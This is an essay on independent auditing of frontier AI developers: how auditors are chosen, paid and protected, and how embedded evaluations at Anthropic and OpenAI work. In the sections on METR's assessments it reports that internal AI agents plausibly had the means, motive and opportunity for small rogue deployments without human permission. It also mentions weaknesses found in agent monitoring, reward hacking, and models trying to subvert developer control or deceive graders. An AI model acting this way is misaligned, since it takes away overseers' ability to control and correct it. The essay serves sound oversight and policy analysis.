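Qualified firms working under formal safeguards reported differently depending on who chose and paid them. This result carries over best to AI auditing, as there is no obvious reason why AI auditors would be immune to the same influence. The effect on pollution carries over less well, because it required a regulator that punished bad results. A developer that faces no penalty for poor audit results may receive a more accurate report and change nothing.

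Gujarat also had many more auditors and clients. The experiment began with 42 audit firms, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organizations dedicated to AI safety evaluation had a few hundred full-time staff between them. These organizations specialize. If only one of them can test properly for biological risk, auditors can't be assigned at random for that work, and an oversight body can't credibly threaten to remove that one from the approved list. With perhaps five major developers as clients, it would take years to collect enough audits to see whether an auditor was lenient. Gujarat's auditors filed more than 13,000 readings in two years, enough to reveal a suspicious cluster just under the limit.

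Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI company. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market can benefit from a reputation for quality, even when clients choose them, but add that recent US history suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

Back-checks are also harder for AI audits than in Gujarat, where the second team sampled the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same methods. A second AI auditor could repeat a count of refusals if the developer had preserved the model version and its filters. But nobody knows the right answer to some questions, such as how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Paying auditors to agree with a back-check would be risky then, because an auditor who found a flaw that the second team missed would look inaccurate and lose money.

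The back-checkers took their own samples, an advantage that AI auditors can copy. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly relied for years on documents from the company and a trustee instead of confirming balances directly with a bank. An AI auditor makes a similar mistake if it accepts logs that the developer's staff prepared when it could have pulled them from the servers itself.

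### Choosing the auditor

A company that can choose its auditor will tend to favor one that finds few problems. The company doesn't have to ask for leniency, since auditors who want the work can guess what will get them hired. The remedy is for someone else to choose. MINT Research reports that Brundage has raised the idea of a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". A regulator or an independent fund could pick from a list of qualified auditors.

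If someone other than the developer chooses the auditor, that selector must know enough to match the auditor to the claim, and the auditor may start with no knowledge of the developer's systems. The developer may also have a legitimate objection, such as an auditor's weak security. It could be allowed to reject an auditor for a stated reason that the selector reviews, but an unrestricted veto would give the choice back to the developer.

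Rotating auditors is a weaker remedy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends rotating assessors who work with a single AI company after a set period, as listed companies in the United Kingdom must do with their auditors. This stops the two sides from becoming too comfortable with each other, but it loses what the auditor has learned. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, and false reports were still common because the next auditor needed the plant's business just as much as the last.

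The Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 may not solve this problem. According to MINT Research, it will require large developers to commission independent audits. If that means each developer hires its own auditor, the law will make audits compulsory but keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### Paying the auditor

The easiest safeguard is to pay auditors the same whatever they find. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers payment to all its outside assessors and never makes it depend on the results. But the hope of being hired again may still influence an auditor's findings.

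An auditor depends more on a client when it also sells that client other services. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. An AI auditor would have a similar conflict of interest if it also sold a developer training data or advice on building safeguards. Banning such sales costs the auditor income and may deprive the developer of good advice, since the people best able to find a flaw often know how to fix it.

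Accountants also limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues report that the threshold is typically 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Above that level, the auditor would lose so much income if the client left that its independence is in doubt. AI auditors may be unable to stay below the threshold because they have so few potential clients. If an auditor earned all its fees from five frontier developers, at least one of them would account for 20% or more. To keep each developer's share at or below 15%, the auditor would have to earn at least a quarter of its fees elsewhere. With a 10% limit, it would have to earn at least half elsewhere.

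It could earn that money by auditing smaller AI companies or doing other work, but this would take specialists away from the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, but they don't propose one. A fee threshold also misses some kinds of dependence. METR would pass because it takes no fees from developers, but it could not do much of its work without their cooperation.

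Some auditors refuse developers' money. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from these companies and their executives, and took no compensation for testing Google's model in an enclave. But both accept free credits for using models, which METR describes as significant and OpenAI counts as a form of compensation. Credits create less dependence than a salary would, though an auditor that needs millions of queries could find them hard to replace. Auditors could disclose what the credits would have cost.

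Others accept payment. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses in its public reports whether they did. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay the startup Irregular to test their models' capacity for harm, according to Irregular's *Anthropic And OpenAI Pay This $450 Million Startup To Test AI’s Capacity* (2025).

### Who else could pay

Donors have paid for much of the field so far. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so donations can support at least one large evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors may also have strong views about AI risk that an auditor would be reluctant to contradict.

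Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund instead. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Even the smallest contribution could pay for several level 2 audits. Of the AI proposals, this is the closest to the arrangement in Gujarat.

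The main weakness of a voluntary fund is that a developer could stop contributing after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give the industry early influence over the rules. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing, but it needs legislation and a body to collect it.

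Insurers could pay too. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural clients for auditors because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has less reason to care about harm its policy excludes or losses above the policy's limit. It might commission a thorough study of medical-record leaks and ignore a small chance of a catastrophe that would bankrupt everyone involved. Large customers could share the cost of an audit, though they would have to agree on who was in charge of it.

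Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these models, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. METR and AVERI have made a start by refusing company cash, but this depends on donations, and neither organization could audit the whole industry.

### Controlling future access

A developer can punish an auditor without reducing the auditor's income by refusing to show it the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this possibility puts implicit pressure on auditors to soften their conclusions or avoid certain disclosures. METR's account of its 2026 exercise suggests that even an independently funded organization faces this pressure.

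The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, a flagship project of people worried about AI safety, ended up helping AI corporations. METR's report gives that argument some support, since companies got credit for taking part and could have left quietly if they disliked the results. But METR also concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized deployments, which a company looking only for good publicity would probably not have chosen as a conclusion.

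The most reliable remedy is a legal right of access, which a company can't withdraw in response to criticism. Until auditors have that right, a contract could guarantee access to every major model for, say, three years, and let the developer end it early only for a serious breach such as a leak. Either remedy may make companies less cooperative. METR says that staff at the four companies put substantial effort into working out the process with it, but a company that has to admit an auditor may provide only what the law or contract requires.

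### Approving the report

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show how much control a developer can have over an auditor's text. Assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contracts defined confidential information broadly enough to include the outputs of any unreleased model or snapshot, the assessor's own work based on them, and the terms of the contract.

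That definition matters when a developer fixes a problem before release, as OpenAI did after SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the 2025 terms, SecureBio would have needed permission to publish that variant's low refusal rate even after the model came out, because the public never received the variant. SecureBio did publish it, so OpenAI must have either given permission or offered less restrictive terms.

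Evaluators have responded with a standard of their own. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues add that it requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence and other possible conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies each part:

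- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its reports.
- It shows developers a draft so that they can identify confidential business information, but doesn't let them remove unfavorable results.
- If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

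These terms protect secrets without letting the developer decide what the auditor concludes. But a developer with less control over the text may share less with the auditor. The auditor also takes on more responsibility for spotting details that could help someone make a weapon.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed a public letter with broader demands, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter covers evaluators who work inside companies, while OpenAI's 2025 terms covered tests before a model's release, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the developer's standard terms were far from what evaluators now consider the minimum.

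| Condition in the letter | What the signatories want | OpenAI's published terms, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control; no ownership by developers or other significant business with them; no payment that depends on findings | OpenAI approves publications; payment never depends on results |
| Several viewpoints | Several organizations, free to report where they disagree with each other or with company staff | OpenAI uses a range of assessors; the excerpts give no right to report disagreements |
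| Transparency | Public methods, findings and contract terms; time-limited redactions for specified reasons only; direct contact with the board | Contract terms are confidential; one excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding | Nothing in the excerpts |
| Access | The same as senior staff doing comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Models intended for release by default; deeper access when the evaluation requires it |

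OpenAI deserves credit for publishing terms that its contracts treated as confidential. Its position on payment also meets the letter's demand. The largest gap between OpenAI's position and the letter's demands is over who controls the text.

The signatories ask for less than the Gujarat experiment would justify. They want companies to rely on independent evaluators but don't ask companies to stop choosing their own. Their demand for secure funding could lead to a central pool, though they don't specify one. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organizations, which may be reluctant to propose that someone else assign their clients or check their work.

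### Shares and future jobs

Many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer used to work for one, and many still own its shares. A lead auditor who held $2 million in shares of her former employer would lose $100,000 if her critical report on the company lowered its value by 5%. She may be unable to avoid this conflict by selling, because several frontier developers have been private companies whose former employees can't easily sell at short notice.

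Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Lead auditors should also disclose indirect holdings, such as a fund that owns shares in the developer. Banning all shareholders from the team would be safer but could leave too few qualified people. Under this compromise, a lead auditor without shares could still put their name to work that a shareholder had done. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings should help, and has improved results in financial auditing.

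The prospect of a job can influence an auditor as much as owning shares can. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to embarrass it now, and an auditor who recently worked there may be judging decisions that they or their friends made. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a person who has left either side may not work for the other, or may not work on audits of that developer.

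Cooling-off periods make it harder for auditors to hire in such a small field. A one-year ban on joining a developer would make auditing jobs less attractive, so auditors might have to pay more to fill them. A ban on recent developer employees would exclude the people who know the current systems best. Brundage and colleagues would let those employees do a narrow technical task as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. This seems reasonable if the audit report names them and describes what they did.

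This conflict is worst when the examiner still works for the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted for the regulator but stayed on Boeing's payroll. Examiners in that position may have to disappoint their employer to delay a product. An auditor who works inside an AI company therefore needs an outside employer to set their pay and decide on promotions, even if they work alongside the developer's staff every day.

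### Lawsuits and safe harbors

An auditor who resists these pressures may still be sued. A developer could sue over a critical report that drove away customers or lowered its share price. A customer who relied on a favorable report could sue if the system failed. Researchers who test a model without a contract may break its terms of service, since the requests they use to look for dangerous behavior can resemble real misuse. The company could then suspend their accounts or threaten legal action.

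Most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so one lawsuit could ruin them even if they won. Brundage and colleagues expect some to respond by declining to audit the highest-risk systems, where an outside check is most valuable. Auditors could buy insurance, but insurers may struggle to price a risk that depends on how widely people use a new model.

The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from legal action or other penalties if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover good-faith testing under disclosed rules if the auditor follows established best practice, reports flaws responsibly and doesn't take or misuse sensitive data. Governments could write this protection into law, and developers could promise in their terms of service not to punish testers who meet the conditions. Software companies already publish similar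 policies for people who report security flaws.

The objection to a broad safe harbor is that it could leave nobody liable. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a hospital assistant that later leaks patients' records. The safe harbor protects the auditor, and the developer argues that passing an independent audit shows it took reasonable care. If a court accepts both arguments, the patients get nothing, and neither company has much reason to be more careful. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and call for a narrow rule that avoids it.

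Legal protection for auditors could be kept narrow by protecting criticism more strongly than approval. An auditor who honestly reports a flaw and turns out to be wrong needs strong protection, because the developer has the motive and the money to sue. Auditors need much less protection when they negligently declare a system safe. False approval was the problem in Gujarat, and protecting it would remove one of the few reasons for auditors to risk displeasing the client. The law could also state that passing an audit does not by itself reduce the developer's liability.

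Auditors who could be sued only for approving a system would be reluctant to approve anything clearly. They might report that nothing had come to their attention, even after doing enough work to support a firmer conclusion. Capping an auditor's liability at a multiple of its fee, except in cases of fraud or gross negligence, would reduce that reluctance. The developer would then have to remain liable for losses above the cap, because otherwise no one would be.

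## Carrying out an audit inside the company

An auditor inside an AI company can test its live systems and question the people who run them, but the auditor depends on the company for a desk, a laptop and permission to talk to staff. Both sides should therefore agree on a procedure before the work starts, when neither side knows yet what the auditor will find.

Auditors have little experience to draw on. According to GovAI, a research group on AI governance, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach.

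### Seven choices before the work starts

GovAI lists seven questions for the auditor and the company to settle, and recommends an answer to each.

| Question | Main options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should the auditor examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All of these, as a minimum |
| How should the auditor gather information? | Live systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar risk work |
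| How long should the work last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When should it happen? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after agreed events, unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Terms on all of these, agreed in advance |
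| What should the public learn? | Nothing, the fact that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The safety employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

GovAI bases these recommendations on the two visits and on industries that have resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't process animals for food without a federal inspector present. But the law requires those businesses to admit inspectors. An AI company can still refuse, so auditors may have to accept weaker terms than GovAI recommends.

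### Scope, access, evidence and interviews

The scope of an audit should include every system, record and team that could show the audited claim to be false. If the scope is too narrow, the report will explain in detail what happened but not why. The Hugging Face investigation had this problem because the agreed scope left out how the agents' behavior arose in training. It would help to include a clause that lets auditors widen the scope when a finding leads outside it.

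The visit can also be too short. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because early drafts of their report left questions open and OpenAI let them come back twice. If OpenAI had refused, their published report would have had gaps that a few more days could have filled. Continuous access avoids this, but a resident auditor may become too friendly with the staff. GovAI therefore suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings from time to time.

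A company that decides when to invite auditors may choose times when it expects a good result. Outsiders can sometimes tell from the dates, if audits follow quiet periods and none covers the months around an incident. The company and the auditor can agree on events that trigger a review, such as internal agents getting new tools or a safety control failing. However, the company will usually know about such an event first, and the auditor relies on the company to report it.

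Even when the contract promises broad access, the company may leave requests unanswered or demand a separate approval for each one. The auditor should keep a dated log of every request, the company's answer and the reason given. GovAI wants companies to grant requests by default and explain any refusal. Even a reasonable refusal leaves part of the claim unchecked, and the auditor has to state which part in the report. At OpenAI, for instance, the evaluators had no direct access to some relevant infrastructure data.

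The auditor gathers evidence by checking whether the systems work as the documents describe. During the March visit, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. METR called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an auditor who had only read the company's policies would almost certainly have missed it.

When a company has selected or tidied up evidence, it often looks suspiciously clean. A sample may contain no failures, or the transcripts may skip a week when the incident log shows a lot of activity. The auditor should ask how staff built each dataset, then draw another sample without their help. METR and Redwood Research asked OpenAI how it had built its datasets and requested a more complete set of transcripts. The incident they were investigating was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis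 to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Auditors who use AI agents this way should read a random sample themselves to see how often the agents are wrong.

Tests on live systems can set off false alarms. GovAI suggests labeling the auditor's activity so that the company can filter out those alerts. But if the staff who handle alerts can see the label, the auditor won't learn how they respond to a real alert.

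Interviews can reveal things nobody has written down, such as which alerts staff routinely ignore. But employees may hold back or move sensitive conversations to channels the auditor can't see. Auditors should be suspicious if everyone repeats the wording of the official policy, or if the company chose all the interviewees. It helps to ask people to demonstrate a task rather than describe it, and to ask several teams the same question. GovAI also suggests asking alignment researchers whether their current methods will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months.

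The auditor should treat one person's statement as a lead to check. For example, an Anthropic employee told METR that the company's main defense against reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how its training tasks are scored) was to make the tasks harder to exploit. An auditor could check this by trying to cheat on a random sample of training tasks.

### Analysis, correction, publication and follow-up

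When analyzing the evidence, the auditor has to decide whether the claim is true and whether the company's evidence supports it. The answers can differ because a company can reach a correct conclusion by poor reasoning, and it may then use the same reasoning on its next model. An auditor who reports only that they agree with the company has probably not considered both questions.

The company then reads a draft and corrects factual errors, including some that only it could spot. It may also dispute the auditor's judgments as if they were factual errors, or change its own documents so that a criticism no longer applies. Readers can't tell that this has happened unless the auditor keeps the earlier version and explains what changed.

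GovAI would let the company redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and not findings that are merely unfavorable. The auditor should be free to say whether the redacted material affects the conclusions. A report that has been redacted too heavily has firm conclusions but little published evidence for them.

Companies may also want to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so if the company has already fixed the flaw or if the finding concerns a past decision. A contract could set a maximum number of days for each kind of finding.

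Some contracts go further and let the company block publication altogether. GovAI notes that such a clause may persuade more companies to take part, but it also lets them hide bad results. The auditor should therefore publish the audit's purpose and expected end date at the start, so that outsiders at least know to ask why if no report follows.

After publication, someone at the company has to be responsible for acting on the findings. GovAI wants a named senior employee to oversee the response, and the company to publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others. In March, Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it, but METR's account describes no formal procedure in case Anthropic had declined. The auditor should test each repair, because a company can mark a problem as solved when it has only changed a policy document.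 If the same weakness turns up in the next audit, the follow-up failed. GovAI also wants contracts to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights in case the agreed procedure doesn't work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Document review is the least intrusive of these methods. The company writes a report on the risks of its models, and the auditor reads it along with some of the supporting evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) published such a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted copy.

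METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* followed in May. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR received a private supplement that included an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. It started work on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered the finished review on April 27.

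Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on the survey, which 16 employees had answered. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR found several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%.
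- Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers implied low risk.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table containing the key question was labeled as being about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
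- METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.

METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic's report had not considered that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. For instance, AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A new model, or one that the company uses only internally, has no such record of public use, so Anthropic would need better evidence than this survey.

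METR published two versions of the review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on April 27, and the updated one anticipates corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. They differ on two points:

| Criticism in the original review | Why METR removed it from the updated review |
|---|---|
| Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees it contacted had never directly answered the question (a significant issue) | METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer |
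| Anthropic's report left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which slightly overstated the result (a minor issue) | METR expected Anthropic to add the word |

The original review therefore reports a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the updated one reports none. Neither correction affects METR's overall conclusion. But the updated version mentions the missing answer only in a footnote and an appendix, so a hurried reader could overlook that Anthropic had counted it as a "no". METR recommends the original to readers, and each version has an appendix explaining the differences. Other auditors should also publish both versions and explain how they differ, because otherwise a company can keep a criticism out of the published review by correcting its own report first.

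Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. The larger weakness was that METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. METR had no reason to think anyone had pressed the employees to change their answers, but an auditor inside the company could have asked them.

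### The Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. All four companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

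METR sorted the evidence into three categories: means (which harmful actions the internal agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against efforts to find and stop it, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

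METR could test the models' means by giving them difficult tasks, but it relied much more on the companies' answers to assess opportunity. It had tested the monitoring from inside only at Anthropic, where an employee had separately arranged the March visit. The conclusion about opportunity is therefore less secure for the other three companies, although working inside Anthropic mainly helped METR find weaknesses that Anthropic had missed.

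The report opens with METR's statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company redacted information important to the report's conclusions. METR itself judged what was important, and it removed some interesting supporting details without marking where. Companies could also have information about them anonymized. The statement therefore supports the general conclusion about the industry, but a reader who wants to judge one company can't tell from it how much information about that company is missing. Because companies could withdraw without any public notice, the public also can't know whether a fifth one did.

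### The September 2026 pledges

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check whether each developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. GovAI reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for the idea.

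Companies have made a vaguer promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that without letting anyone into its offices, so the accord is much easier to keep than Amodei's or Altman's promise.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants in the same position would probably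 have to withdraw.

Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. The access is still valuable, because METR's employee found real flaws in three weeks without any legal power. But the public should think of embedded evaluators as invited investigators rather than regulators.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

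Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. But Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

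OpenAI announced its four agreements on November 16. It can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms in more detail. In the table, reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results, and interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings.

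| Arrangement | People and length | Scope | Access | Control over the report, and what the assessor may say about limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff; ongoing | Risk assessments; Amodei's pledge also mentions safety commitments, incidents and training | Employee-like | Anthropic may redact but not veto; METR may say that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them |
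| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff; four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess |
| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the quality of its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact and ask for a delay |
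| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI; six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI may redact, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models; it may report refused requests and their effect |
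| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers; a continuing collaboration | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internals of models in training | OpenAI may redact and ask for a delay; Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic, but the public doesn't necessarily see more as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

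Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. However, METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. This disclosure is honest and useful, but it can't replace the evidence. Readers can accept a redacted measurement if they trust the person who took it, but when experts disagree about what the evidence means, readers who can't see it can't judge which interpretation is right.

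METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

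Apollo Research's agreement is the one at OpenAI most closely tied to specific safety claims. It covers the four claims about subversion that Apollo wants every developer to be able to make: that training didn't reward it, that strong tests don't elicit it, that no model has attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be discovered.

Apollo will publish one report on the claim about training and another on the remaining claims. Readers know in advance which four conclusions to expect, so it is harder to leave out an awkward topic without their noticing. The claim about internal use will be the hardest to confirm, since a single undetected attempt would make it false.

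A more serious gap in Transluce's agreement is that Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it, although the risks of internal models are one of the main reasons to work inside a company. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

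Apollo is also not allowed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI attests to it in a formal statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and describe how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is reasonable in that employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is weak evidence. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and no record of it survives. Apollo can't confirm this independently, and OpenAI has an obvious reason not to attest to it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. A better rule might let the auditor publish an account labeled as unconfirmed if two employees gave it separately and the company had a chance to reply.

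### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, but several researchers think OpenAI's terms fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter people with serious concerns from calling.

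OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list and request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it chose these because they matter most for checking key safety claims.

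Both descriptions can be accurate. The assessors will see checkpoints, training data and transcripts that outside evaluators have rarely seen, and access chosen to suit a particular claim may be more useful than general access. But it is not the access Altman promised. Transluce, which has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. An employee can follow up a remark made over lunch without the company's permission, and an investigator looking for unanticipated problems needs similar freedom.

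It should become clearer in 2027 whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is only late in keeping it. Early that year, Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access, but they haven't finalized the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. So far OpenAI has mostly addressed questions about access. A more demanding test will be whether it delays a training run or a release because of an assessor's findings.

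### Whether Goodfire's work is an audit

Goodfire will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

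Goodfire's work isn't an audit as Brundage and colleagues define the term, because Goodfire isn't testing a stated claim or compliance with a standard, and its main readers are the people whose work it examines. Its plan to publish what it learns doesn't make the work an audit, because a company's own research team might publish the same kind of findings.

The work may still do more for safety than a formal audit would. If Goodfire discovers during training that a model is learning to deceive its graders, OpenAI can act before the model is finished, whereas an auditor might report the problem months later. Goodfire's methods could also help auditors elsewhere. But OpenAI presents all four organizations as assessors, so readers may wrongly assume that Goodfire has independently checked the models it is helping to improve.

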